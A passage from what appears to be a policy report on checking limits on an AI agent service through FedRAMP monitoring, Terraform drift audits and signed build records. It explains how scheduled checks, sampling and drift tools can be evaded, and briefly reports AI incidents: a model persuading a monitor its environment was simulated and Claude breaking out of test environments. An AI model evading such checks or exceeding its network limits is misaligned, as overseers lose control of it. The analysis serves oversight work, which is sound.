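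Liability deters precise lies better than vague statements, because a claim such as "escorted access" is much harder to prove false than a score of 104. There is no public sign of a False Claims Act case over GCC High. An AI regulator should therefore want operators to state each limit precisely enough to be proved false, such as "no outbound connections except to this address". It would also need its own penalty for operators that sell nothing to the federal government, because the act protects only federal money.

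### The agent service under Rev5

Suppose the operator of the agent service tells a regulator that the service runs on a cloud with a moderate Rev5 authorization. That authorization covers the cloud company's part of the work. Cloud.gov customers, for example, can inherit or share about 60% of the 323 controls but are solely responsible for the remaining 130 or so. FedRAMP tells agencies to configure the accounts, data flows and logging that they manage themselves. The operator likewise sets the firewall rule and the database credential in the example, so the regulator would learn nothing about them from the cloud company's authorization.

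An authorization of the agent service itself would be more useful. The moderate and high baselines both include "information flow enforcement" and "least privilege", according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a listing of the catalogue, so an assessor should have examined both the outbound rule and the read-only credential. But an organisation largely decides which flows to allow, so the regulator would have to read the security plan to find out whether the rule permits connections only to the model's interface or to much more. Given the GCC High case, the regulator should also check the assessor's report for a record of the test, including which forbidden connection the assessor tried, from which machine and on what date.

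The authorization process is poorly suited to checking the 64-processor cap. The baselines exist to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an operator could go from 64 processors to 640 without harming any of these. The assessor would have had little reason to test the cap unless the operator had written it into its security plan.

Six months later, the regulator could consult the monthly files. The inventory might show extra machines, if the operator had listed them. Vulnerability scans look mainly for known software flaws, so they could easily miss a change an engineer had made, such as widening the firewall rule or giving the agent a credential that can change records. Unless the operator reported it, such a change could go unnoticed until the next annual assessment.

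## FedRAMP 20x: automated checks repeated every few days

FedRAMP 20x tries to close the year-long gap between Rev5 assessments by requiring providers to write programs that test their security measures every few days, and to record the results in machine-readable form. An independent assessor examines both the measures and the programs once a year. FedRAMP ran two pilots of this approach and then, on 24 June 2026, published the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both 20x and Rev5.

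### Indicators and classes

A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of an outcome that the provider must keep showing it achieves. One example is "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." The indicators serve the same purpose under 20x as NIST's controls do under Rev5. There are 46 indicators, down from 60 in the pilot, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), and more than 150 other rules also apply.

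The provider decides how to achieve each outcome and explains its choices in a Security Decision Record, which replaces the old system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to describe its measures for each indicator, how often it repeats them, and how it knows they are in place and working. The provider supplies the record in prose and in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read. An agency could therefore use a program to compare this month's record with last month's, which would be hard with a 125-page plan. If a statement about a security measure goes out of date, the provider must treat it as a vulnerability and fix it, as it would a software flaw.

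FedRAMP sorts services into four classes, from A (minimal assurance) to D (significant assurance). Higher classes have stricter requirements for the provider's own checks.

| Class | Closest older level | Checks on machines and software | Automated methods per indicator | History of results in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Monthly, recommended | Optional | Optional |
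| B | Low | Every 7 days | At least 1, recommended | Summaries for 30 days and up to a year |
| C | Moderate | Every 3 days | At least 2 | The same summaries, plus daily data for up to a year |
| D | High | Not yet set for 20x | At least 4 | More than Class C, details not yet set |

Class A applicants need a recent certification from another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report that many software companies already buy. They must then address only seven indicators, though these include limits on network traffic and the logging of changes. In the other classes, the yearly independent assessment must cover every indicator.

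Applicants in every class must also show the results of their own checks on the state of the service from the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, the independent assessment must normally be no more than three months old. FedRAMP (2026) lets an assessor update an older assessment by reviewing what has changed, provided it is no more than nine months old. By contrast, Microsoft's GCC High file was under review for almost five years.

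No agency has to approve a service before FedRAMP does. This avoids the position FedRAMP was in with GCC High, when the Justice Department had already approved and deployed the service. It also puts more of the initial judgement on FedRAMP's small staff.

### When the rules start and end

FedRAMP intends the 2026 rules to remain valid until 31 December 2028. Most of the rules for 20x have applied to new applicants since 4 July 2026. They apply to existing certificate holders from 1 January 2027, with a grace period that generally lasts until the first independent assessment they start after that date.

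From 4 July, providers could voluntarily adopt the rules that set the intervals between checks. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) chose the December date to match a June directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on how quickly federal bodies must deal with vulnerabilities.

Applications for Classes B and C opened on 31 August, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). Class D under 20x is still at the pilot stage. FedRAMP plans to add indicators for that class, including some on foreign ownership, control or influence. A regulator may see new certificates of either type, Rev5 or 20x, until FedRAMP stops taking Rev5 submissions in June 2027.

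### The indicators closest to the agent's limits

The indicator on restricting network traffic comes closest to the agent service's limit on outbound connections. It requires the provider to review its machines repeatedly to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". The appropriate configuration depends on the service. A provider that allows connections to any web address could argue that its product needs them, so the regulator has to read the measure the provider chose as well as the result of the check.

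The least-privilege indicator is relevant to the read-only database credential because it requires repeated reviews to ensure that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. An AI agent may not count as a user or a device, but another indicator, on temporary and narrowly defined permissions, expressly covers "non-user accounts and services", which should include the agent's account. The operator still decides what the agent needs, so if the operator concludes in September that the agent needs to edit records, it can grant write access without failing either indicator.

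Four more indicators concern how the provider keeps any limit in force. One requires it to manage configurations automatically and review them repeatedly for drift, and another requires it to keep evaluating and testing them, "especially infrastructure as code". Together they should lead the operator to compare the firewall rule in its text files with the rule on the running machine, and to test changes to those files.

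Under the indicator on redeployment, engineers should make changes "wherever reasonable" by editing the version-controlled files and having software rebuild the affected parts, instead of altering a running machine by hand. The files then carry a history of who changed what, and a rebuild will usually remove any change made by hand. The words "wherever reasonable" leave room for emergency repairs, which are a common reason for opening a firewall by hand.

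The strictest of the four, Enforcing Intended State, requires software to report a difference and put the machine back as it was. If such software checked the firewall every five minutes, an accidental opening would rarely last longer than that. FedRAMP publishes an optional and a compulsory version of this indicator, but does not specify in its list which version applies to which class. Class A applicants need not address it, since it isn't one of their seven indicators. A regulator dealing with a Class B or C service would benefit from asking which version the provider follows.

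None of these indicators mentions processing capacity. The drift indicator would cover the 64-processor cap if the operator had written the cap into the intended configuration. Otherwise, the best evidence would be the automatic inventory, from which a regulator could count the processors itself.

### What counts as evidence

In its firewall example, FedRAMP asks for proof that the blocking rule is in place and that it blocks traffic. Under Class C, the operator of the agent service could automate both checks. One program would fetch the current rule from the cloud company and compare it with the approved file. Another would try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine and record whether the attempt failed.

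FedRAMP requires at least two automated methods for each Class C indicator and says the methods should both verify and validate. It does not require any of them to attempt the forbidden action. A provider could probably satisfy an undemanding assessor with one program that reads the firewall rule and another that counts blocked connections, but neither would reveal a route the firewall doesn't cover.

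FedRAMP also prohibits providers from using generative AI to produce the evidence it calls "deterministic telemetry", which it defines as reproducible observations taken directly from an authoritative source. Anthropic's experience supports this caution, because one of its monitors accepted a model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Such a claim would not change the result of a program that compares two firewall rules.

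FedRAMP has loosened its ban on screenshots as evidence. In the second pilot, its *Persistent Validation and Assessment* said that assessors "MUST NOT rely on screenshots, configuration dumps, or other static output" except when assessing the process that produced them. The 2026 rules require assessors to verify that the measures match the documentation and work as intended, and an explanatory note reads "don't simply review documentation or screenshots". The word "simply" suggests that a screenshot may now support other evidence, and the note does not mention configuration dumps.

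A screenshot of the agent service's outbound rule shows one rule on one machine at one moment, all chosen by the person who took it. An assessor who watches the comparison program run can ask for a different machine, or break the rule on a test copy to check whether the program detects the change.

### What checks every three days can miss

In the second pilot, providers had to complete the checks on machines and software every seven days at the low level and every three days at the moderate level. Checks on everything else, such as staff procedures, were due every three months. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) keeps all three intervals, with Class B in place of low and Class C in place of moderate. Providers of Rev5 services in Classes C and D must now run the machine checks once a month.

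FedRAMP also recommends a wider search for weaknesses in anything likely to drift, at least monthly in Class B and every 14 days in Class C. These searches do not replace the more frequent compulsory checks.

Suppose the provider checks the firewall every T hours, and someone opens it at a random moment and closes it d hours later. The check catches the opening only if it falls within those d hours. For an opening shorter than the interval, this means that the opening has to start during the last d hours before a check, which is a fraction d/T of the interval. The probability of catching it is therefore

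P = min(1, d/T).

If checks run every 72 hours and the firewall is open for two hours, the probability P that a check detects it is 2/72, or about 2.8%. If the firewall stays open, the next check will detect it, after 36 hours on average and 72 at most.

| Time between checks | Chance of catching a 2-hour opening | Chance of catching a 24-hour opening | Average time before a check finds a lasting opening |
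|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 3 days (Class C) | 2.8% | 33% | 36 hours |
| 7 days (Class B) | 1.2% | 14% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days (about the Rev5 interval) | 0.3% | 3.3% | 15 days |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 0.3% | 6 months |

Checking every three days is thus a large improvement when an engineer forgets to close the firewall, but it does very little to catch one who opens it for an afternoon. Repeated openings are somewhat more likely to be caught. If an engineer opened the firewall for two hours once a week, at unrelated times, the checks would have about a 52% chance of catching at least one of 26 openings in six months. To be sure of catching every two-hour opening, the provider would have to check at least every two hours, which is not difficult for a program that reads one firewall rule.

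If the provider runs two methods 36 hours apart and each can detect an opening by itself, the chance of catching a two-hour opening doubles to 5.6%. Running both at the same moment does not improve the chance.

The formula also assumes that openings start at random. The operator runs the checks, so it knows the timetable and could avoid ever being caught by opening the firewall just after one check and closing it before the next. An authority could prevent this by triggering checks at unpredictable moments, still averaging one every 72 hours. If the timing of each check did not depend on when the last one happened, even an operator watching for checks would have about a 2.7% chance of being caught during each two-hour opening. But a lasting opening would go undetected for 72 hours on average instead of 36.

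Sampling can weaken the checks much further. FedRAMP lets providers examine a sample of "effectively identical" machines, unless this would make detection less efficient or less effective. If one machine in a large fleet has drifted and each check covers a fresh random tenth of the fleet, the provider would take about four weeks on average to find it, even with checks every three days. The permission is also slightly circular, because it depends on the machines being identical, and the purpose of the check is to find any that no longer are. FedRAMP notes that many modern services with good automation have no need to sample.

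A violation can also persist after it is found. The provider first evaluates it, and FedRAMP then recommends a time for fixing it or at least reducing the risk. In Class C, this time ranges from two days for the most serious and exposed weaknesses to 192 days for the least. Seriousness depends on the likely impact on federal agencies, so an outbound rule that was too broad but put no agency's data at risk could reasonably get a time close to 192 days, even if it let an AI agent reach the whole internet.

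### What a log of every change adds

A check every three days samples the environment's state, so it has only a 2.8% chance of catching the two-hour opening. A change log records events, with one entry when the engineer widens the rule and another when the engineer restores it. If the provider reads a complete log every 72 hours, it is almost certain to find the opening, although up to three days late.

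Logging also records violations that automatic enforcement corrects before the next check. If software closes the firewall five minutes after someone opens it, a later check will find nothing wrong. Only the log would show that an engineer has been opening the firewall every Friday.

FedRAMP's indicators require providers to log and monitor changes, collect logs in a central, tamper-resistant system, and review them repeatedly. But the provider chooses which events to log, so an assessor has to check that they include changes to firewall rules, credentials and processor quotas. Logs from one cloud account also don't show activity in a second account that the provider hasn't disclosed.

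Even a complete record of configuration changes doesn't show what happened while the firewall was open, so the authority would also need network traffic records to find out whether the agent used the opening. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, nobody had to change a setting during the run because the route to the internet already existed. A change log that began with the run would have been empty, but traffic records would have shown the outside connections.

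### The evidence so far

The two pilots showed that providers could build such checks and that FedRAMP could review them. The first ran in 2025 and was close to a proof of concept. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, 13 of which FedRAMP reviewed during that phase. It attributes the backlog to unexpectedly high demand and to the government shutdown that autumn, which made the backlog worse.

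The second pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and tested the approach at the moderate level. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It granted the first authorizations on 6 March and had authorized six more providers by 27 April. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools. Reviews went noticeably faster when the provider had clearly defined what would make a check fail, and when the assessor had reviewed the checks' code. For the agent service, the provider might specify that a check fails if any outbound rule permits a destination other than the model's interface.

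FedRAMP also reported that assessors liked the pilot's collaborative style but "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". Two firms could therefore have examined the same provider quite differently while both believing they had done what FedRAMP wanted.

On 2 November 2026 FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x, for the AI search company Perplexity. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the certification allows the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture to use Perplexity's enterprise product and its programming interface. OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certification. Seven services held the new Class A certification by early November, and nearly 100 products,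 including one from Anthropic, had begun the process.

These numbers are good evidence that AI companies can get through 20x, but not that the checks catch violations. FedRAMP's review of the second pilot does not report how many violations the automated checks found, how long those violations had lasted, or how many others the checks missed but the assessors found. Any of these figures would be more useful to a regulator than another count of certificates.

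Perplexity's certification also came five weeks before the three-day interval became mandatory, so it alone does not show that the company was already checking that often. The certified product includes live web search, so "Class C" does not mean that an AI system has no internet access.

### The provider writes and runs the checks

An obvious objection is that the operator of the agent service tests itself. It writes the program that reads the firewall rule, decides which machines to check and stores the results. It could exclude a machine, by mistake or on purpose, or write a check that always passes.

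FedRAMP has assessors examine the checking process itself. The pilot rules required them to test whether the automated processes were effective, complete and sound, and whether they covered every resource in the assessment scope. In its current, shorter guidance, FedRAMP still tells assessors to examine the "validation systems" behind the indicators. Providers must also treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability, so a check that stops running should itself appear as a problem to fix.

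Reviewing the code is a good way to catch honest mistakes. An assessor can notice that the code queries three accounts when the inventory lists four, and fixing it improves every later check. A day spent on the code may well be more useful than a day spent inspecting machines, since the code runs more than 120 times a year at the Class C interval.

It protects much less well against dishonesty, because the assessor comes only once a year and the operator can alter the program the following week. The provider also still normally hires the assessor, as Microsoft did for GCC High. FedRAMP made one useful change in the pilot by forbidding assessors to recommend for or against authorization. The 2026 rules require them to write an overall summary that includes any failures and disputes. An assessor can no longer leave out its doubts without breaking a rule, but it still risks annoying a client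 by including them.

Another, milder worry is that providers will learn to satisfy the automated checks without becoming more secure. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* attributes this concern to critics of the new vulnerability rules. Coalfire was one of the two firms that assessed GCC High and has a commercial interest in how assessments work, but the concern is plausible because a provider that has to show a passing result every three days has some reason to write checks that pass easily.

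A regulator could reduce its dependence on the operator by running a few checks itself. If the operator gave it a read-only account with the cloud company, the regulator's own program could fetch the firewall rule, the number of running processors and the change log whenever the regulator chose. The operator could then no longer falsify the answers without the cloud company's help. It could still leave an account undisclosed, so the regulator would also want the cloud company to confirm which accounts the operator holds. FedRAMP does not require either arrangement. The agencies that buy certified services mostly depend on what the provider reports, and the 2026 rules move that reporting from monthly files towards shared quarterly reports. Customers may therefore learn of a violation long after the provider's program finds it.

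### Rules written to protect federal data

FedRAMP's indicators protect the information that agencies put into cloud services. They were useful for AI limits in the examples above only because some of the measures that protect data, such as firewalls and narrow permissions, also restrict what an agent can do. Where protecting data and restricting an agent require different measures, FedRAMP requires the ones that protect data.

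FedRAMP defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Suppose the agent service got past its firewall and broke into an unrelated company, much as Claude did from its test environments. If no agency's data was at risk, the definition would not cover the break-in, although an AI regulator would surely want to hear about it the same day.

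The drift checks have a similar gap, because they compare the running environment with the configuration the provider currently intends. Suppose the operator edits its source file in June to raise the processor cap from 64 to 640, has a colleague approve the edit and redeploys the service in the recommended way. The running environment matches the file, so every check passes. FedRAMP has rules on notifying customers of significant changes, but it defines a significant change by its likely effect on security or privacy, and a tenfold increase in computing power may have no such effect. The regulator would catch the change only if it had kept its own copy of the limit the operator declared in March and compared the running environment with that.

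## Auditing infrastructure code: an outbound traffic rule followed from file to running system

A regulator needs the limits declared in March in an exact form to compare them with the running environment. An operator that uses infrastructure as code already has them in that form. For the agent service, the outbound limit is a few lines in a text file, and software builds the firewall rule from those lines. FedRAMP's drift indicator requires providers to look for differences between the file and the rule but lets them choose the method. An auditor can follow the limit through four stages: the file, the planned change, the recorded state and the live rule.

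### From the file to the firewall

In Terraform, a widely used tool made by the company HashiCorp, the operator might write:

```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "agent" {
  name = "agent-outbound"
  egress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.10/32"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "agent" {
  # image and machine size omitted
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.agent.id]
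}
```

The "egress" block allows outbound connections to a single address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. In this example, the address stands for the model's interface. The last setting attaches the group to the agent's machine. Without that setting, AWS would use the network's default group, which allows all outbound traffic unless someone has changed it.

An auditor learns from the file what the operator meant to build and, if the operator keeps old versions, who changed the file and when. Comments in the file are less reliable. In an example from the security company Trend Micro, the comment "Allow outbound access to trusted destinations" appears above the inbound rule. The file may also name a variable instead of the address, and the auditor then needs the file that holds the variable's value.

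Before changing anything, Terraform produces a plan. It reads the current settings of the resources it manages from the cloud company, compares them with the files, and lists what it would create, change or destroy. For a new service, the plan should show one new group with one outbound rule. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that Terraform is not guaranteed to carry out exactly those actions later unless engineers save the plan. An auditor should therefore ask for the saved plan that the engineers applied.

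Terraform then records the result in a state file, which links each entry in the code to the identifier of a real resource. The auditor can use these links to find the agent's security group among perhaps hundreds on AWS. The file's settings date from Terraform's last update to it, so they record only what the rule was at that time.

To find the current rule, the auditor has to query AWS, and should fetch both the group's rules and the list of groups attached to the machine. HashiCorp's tutorial shows why both are necessary. The reader builds a web server with one security group, then creates a second group by hand and replaces the first with it. The original group still matches the file exactly but no longer applies to the server. If an engineer did this to the agent's machine, the new group would normally allow all outbound traffic.

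### Rejecting a file before deployment

Under policy as code, a program reads each proposed change and blocks it if it breaks a written rule. The following short policy for the agent service, in Python, reads a Terraform plan that engineers have exported as JSON:

```python
import json

APPROVED = {"203.0.113.10/32"}
plan = json.load(open("plan.json"))

for item in plan["resource_changes"]:
    if item["type"] == "aws_security_group":
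        new = item["change"]["after"] or {}
        for rule in new.get("egress") or []:
            targets = (rule.get("cidr_blocks") or []) \
                    + (rule.get("ipv6_cidr_blocks") or [])
            if not set(targets) <= APPROVED:
                raise SystemExit("Rejected: " + item["address"])
```

If an engineer changes the address to 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address, the program stops with an error. The deployment stops too, as long as the operator's deployment system always runs the policy and engineers can't skip it.

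The exact wording of a policy determines what it catches. The Datadog rule mentioned earlier flags a group only if it allows every protocol to every address, so a file that opens just port 443 to the whole internet would pass. Another Datadog rule flags any outbound rule for 0.0.0.0/0, whatever the protocol. Read literally, that rule would still miss a file that lists the two halves of the internet separately, as 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1. The sample policy would reject both halves because it allows only what it lists.

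The sample policy has gaps of its own. It does not check the port or any firewall rule written as a separate resource outside the group. Terraform allows such rules, and HashiCorp's tutorial uses them. An auditor can find such gaps by submitting test files that should fail, written in each form that Terraform accepts.

Ready-made policies also come with severity ratings, which reflect their makers' priorities. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Security Group allows unrestricted egress traffic misconfiguration detected in code* rates an open outbound rule as low severity, and Datadog rates it medium. The drift tool tfdrift, which Bhagvanthakur (2026) presents in *Demo*, puts changes to outbound rules in its most serious class. An operator that blocks only "high" findings could truthfully report a clean scan while the agent could reach the whole internet.

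### What scanners miss

A static scanner applies a large collection of such policies to files without running anything. It is good at finding settings that are dangerous wherever they occur, such as a password in plain text or a database open to the public. It cannot check whether an operator has kept a promise to a regulator to allow only one address unless someone writes a policy for that.

Scanners also miss many mistakes that they could in principle find. For *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 241 Kubernetes files, each with one deliberate mistake, to represent 79 security recommendations. They ran ten scanners on the files with default rules. The best, KICS, detected violations of 43 recommendations, or 54.4%. Five of the 79 recommendations concerned network rules. No scanner detected violations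 of more than two of those five, and six scanners, including KICS, detected none.

These were Kubernetes files, so the percentages may not carry over to Terraform. The scoring was generous, though, because a scanner got credit for a recommendation if it caught any one of several versions of the mistake. Having more rules did not reliably improve coverage. Kubescape covered 43% of the recommendations with 262 rules, while Polaris covered 52% with 44. For checking a single declared limit, a short policy written for the purpose is probably more useful than a large scanner.

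Scanners can also raise false alarms. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) tested a leading rule-based scanner, GLITCH, on 80 files for Puppet, another infrastructure tool. GLITCH found 94% of the problems human experts had marked, but only 42% of its alarms were correct. In one case, it reported a harmless default username as a secret. Mei and Fu used a small language model to filter out false alarms, which improved the overall results considerably.

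By contrast, Hu, Bu and colleagues, in *Characterizing Static Analysis Alerts for Terraform Manifests*, found no false alarms among 74 alerts from the scanner Checkov at one company. They seem to have counted an alert as correct whenever something in the code had caused it, which is a much easier standard to meet than requiring that the problem matter. The two results are therefore hardly comparable, and an operator that quotes a false-alarm rate should explain how it counted false alarms.

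A scan can also fail without anyone noticing. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of infrastructure code written by language models, notes that scanner output "degrades silently" when the scanner cannot parse a file. The study ran three scanners on 1,196 files and kept a machine-readable list to prove that each scanner had covered every file. A regulator should ask for the same list, because a report with no findings looks the same whether the scanner read all the files or half of them.

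### How drift arises

Even a perfect file becomes inaccurate once someone changes the environment without editing the file. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers bypass the code. During an outage, engineers use whatever tool is fastest. When tuning performance, they try many settings, which is easier in the cloud company's web console than by editing and deploying a file for each trial. When debugging, they switch on extra logging or temporary dashboards, which infrastructure code supports poorly. These reasons are all legitimate, but drift arises when nobody copies the changes back into the files.

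Drift can also come from software, such as automatic scaling, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, or from mistakes made by the cloud company's own systems. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes how a brief fault could leave a new machine without its intended security group even though Terraform reports success. In the agent's case, the file, the policy check and the deployment log would all look right, but the limit would never have been in force.

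### Comparing the record with the cloud

Terraform offers two comparisons, and an auditor needs to know which one the operator ran. A "refresh-only" plan compares the state file with the live resources and lists what has changed outside Terraform. An ordinary plan compares the code with the live resources and proposes changes that would make the resources match the code.

If someone opens the agent's outbound rule by hand and then approves the refresh-only plan, Terraform copies the open rule into the state file but leaves the code unchanged. Later refresh-only plans won't show the change, but an ordinary plan will still include closing the rule. The auditor should therefore run an ordinary plan from the approved files.

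Engineers can also make an ordinary plan omit differences with a setting called ignore_changes, which excludes chosen attributes from the comparison. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide, gives an example in which a machine runs a different system image from the one in the code, and Terraform still reports "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date." The setting has legitimate uses, such as stopping Terraform from undoing automatic scaling. An auditor can search the files for it in seconds and ask about each instance.

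Frequent comparisons produce more alerts than people will read. To reduce them, tfdrift sorts changes into four severity levels using about 60 rules. Bhagvanthakur tested it on a trial AWS system with 847 resources and over 150 workspaces, which are separately managed sets of Terraform files. He introduced 62 changes: 8 affected security, 11 affected operations, 9 affected labels and similar details, and 34 came from automatic scaling. Showing only the two highest severity levels cut the alerts by 73%, from 62 to 17.

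Bhagvanthakur reports that tfdrift kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but the underlying count is seven of eight, or 87.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all, and Bhagvanthakur calls the result directional. The 73% figure also depends on the mix of changes, more than half of which came from automatic scaling.

Some of the changes dismissed as noise are evidence for an AI regulator. For example, Bhagvanthakur suggests ignoring changes to the desired capacity of an automatic scaling group, which is the number of machines it should run. But that number largely determines whether the agent service stays under 64 processors. The test also revealed another silent failure. At first, tfdrift could not scan 80% of the workspaces because files with variable values were missing. After Bhagvanthakur made it find those files automatically,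 15% still failed.

### Repairing the code automatically

Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, uses AI agents to update the code to match the cloud. It starts from the cloud provider's log of commands, which covers changes made through any tool, so it can find resources that Terraform has no record of. A language model labels each command that changed something. NSync then removes the commands that cancel each other out and edits the Terraform files until they describe the live environment.

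The researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They deployed an altered copy of each project from a second workspace and gave NSync the original files and the log. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then proposed no changes except to register the newly found resources. NSync succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent. On single attempts, the rates were 80% and 49%. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so a current model might well do better.

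These numbers measure how well NSync updates code, but a successful update can be a problem for a regulator. NSync writes every lasting change into the files, and Yang and colleagues leave deciding which changes to reverse to future work. If an engineer opened the agent's outbound rule, NSync would add the open rule to the code, and the next drift check would pass. The operator can prevent this by checking the repaired files against its policy before accepting them.

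NSync also discards some events that a regulator would want to see. If an engineer attached an open security group to the agent's machine and detached it two hours later, NSync would drop both commands because they cancel each other out. The regulator therefore still needs the original log.

### When the checking tool is wrong

All these comparisons depend on the tools returning correct answers. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a failure in which a program tests whether a machine is reachable by contacting its last known address, but the network has since given that address to another device. The other device responds, and the program reports that the machine is healthy.

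Their system, RIVA, divides the work between two AI agents. One devises and runs checks, and the other judges the results, but only after K different tools have examined the same property. The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, a set of Microsoft exercises in which agents diagnose faults in cloud services. In some runs, they made one tool, either the one that fetches logs or the one that fetches performance figures, return an empty answer.

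| System | All tools working | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two checks per property, RIVA averaged 50.0% with a faulty tool, against 27.3% for the single agent. But the single agent did almost as well with a faulty tool as with working ones, and RIVA did better with a faulty tool, which suggests that chance affected the results considerably. The second check probably accounts for much of RIVA's advantage, because with only one check per property (K = 1) the same two agents did no better than one. Abuzakuk and colleagues instead attribute most of the advantage to the division of labour.

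The last row contains zeros because the exercises rarely offered three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. A regulator that demanded three independent confirmations of every limit could also end up with no verdicts. The exercises cover general faults, not drift from Terraform files, but a 50% success rate is too low to let such a system certify an environment unsupervised.

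### Resources outside the code

An auditor can run an ordinary Terraform plan from the approved files and see no changes even though the agent has unrestricted internet access through a machine that an engineer started by hand in the web console. Terraform checks only the resources it manages, so the plan would not include that machine.

The remedy is a full inventory. The auditor uses the cloud company's interface to list every machine and security group in every region, removes those that appear in the state files, and asks the operator to explain the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that constantly scanning a whole account takes many requests and can exceed the cloud company's limits on them. The auditor can make fewer requests by taking a full inventory occasionally and checking the command log for anything created in between.

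An inventory still doesn't show what software is on each machine. HashiCorp notes that Terraform will not detect applications that someone installs on a virtual machine. Proof of what software a machine has loaded has to come from another source, such as remote attestation.

### Limits set elsewhere in the account

The Terraform files may contain only one of the agent's three limits. The processor quota belongs to the AWS account, and Amazon can raise it without any change to the files. The database may hold its own list of permissions. An administrator in another department may also be able to rewrite the firewall rule. At the company that Hu and colleagues studied, five of the ten engineers surveyed were unwilling to fix alerts about access permissions, and two said they had no authority over the authentication or data-replication settings involved.

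Account-wide policies can close much of this gap. On AWS, an organisation can set "service control policies", which limit what anyone in an account may do, including its administrators. The operator could use one to stop everyone except the deployment system from changing security groups. Another could block all regions but one, so that nobody could get around that region's quota of 64 by starting machines in others. These policies do not bind the organisation's management account, so the auditor has to find out who controls it. The auditor also has to read the quotas and the database permissions directly, because a policy that limits who can change a setting does not show what the setting is.

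### A correct rule that does not work

The outbound rule on AWS may match the file exactly and still fail to contain the agent. If the machine has two security groups, AWS allows whatever either of them allows. Security groups also filter traffic by IP address, so if the model's interface shares its address with other services, the agent can reach those too. The address might belong to a relay that forwards traffic anywhere.

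To detect this, the auditor needs a live probe, an effectiveness test run from the agent's own machine. The probe should try several forbidden routes, including another address, another port, an IPv6 connection and a name lookup that carries data. It should also try the permitted connection, which should succeed. If that fails too, the probe or the machine's network may be broken, and the other failures don't show that the rule works. The auditor can use network logs to confirm that the attempts came from the right machine, which guards against the kind of error in the example from Abuzakuk and colleagues.

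To detect a relay, the probe has to connect to the permitted address and request a forbidden destination through it, because a test that only tries to bypass the rule would miss the relay.

### A repository that is not the one deployed

An operator could show the auditor one set of files while its engineers deploy from another. This can happen without fraud, since an engineer might deploy an old version or a copy with local edits. Yang and colleagues created their test cases in a similar way. Two workspaces controlled the same cloud resources, and the first had no record of what the second had done.

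A signed build record ties a deployment to particular files. Each time the deployment system applies a change, it records the time, the account, the saved plan, the results of the policy checks and a fingerprint of the files. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the files' contents, and it changes if a single character changes. The system signs the record with a key that the engineers cannot use. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the files it was shown, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature.

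The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the key. If the operator runs the deployment system, the operator's administrators could sign a false record. Having an outside company run the system would make this harder. Sending each record to the regulator as soon as it is made would also make it harder, because the operator could not then rewrite the history before an inspection.

The records also make the cloud company's command log much easier to use. Every change to the agent's firewall that the log shows over six months should match a signed deployment record. Any change without a matching record was made some other way, and the auditor can ask the operator who made it and why.

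## TikTok and Oracle: a verification scheme the US government rejected

TikTok proposed to the US government that the American software company Oracle do much more than run the deployment system. Oracle would also store US users' data, inspect the source code, build the app from it and monitor the network traffic. The government negotiated for more than two years and then refused, partly because some data would still reach China and partly because it did not believe it could detect violations.

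TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has large operations in China, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could use the company to collect data on Americans or to influence which videos they saw. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business. The company and the government then negotiated over an alternative, and TikTok submitted its final draft of a national security agreement in August 2022. In March 2023 officials told the company that they would accept only a sale. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 if ByteDance did not sell.

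TikTok's lawsuit put much of the negotiation on the public record. The main documents are the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). The appendix is a collection of filings, including sworn declarations by David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, and Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who gave evidence for TikTok.

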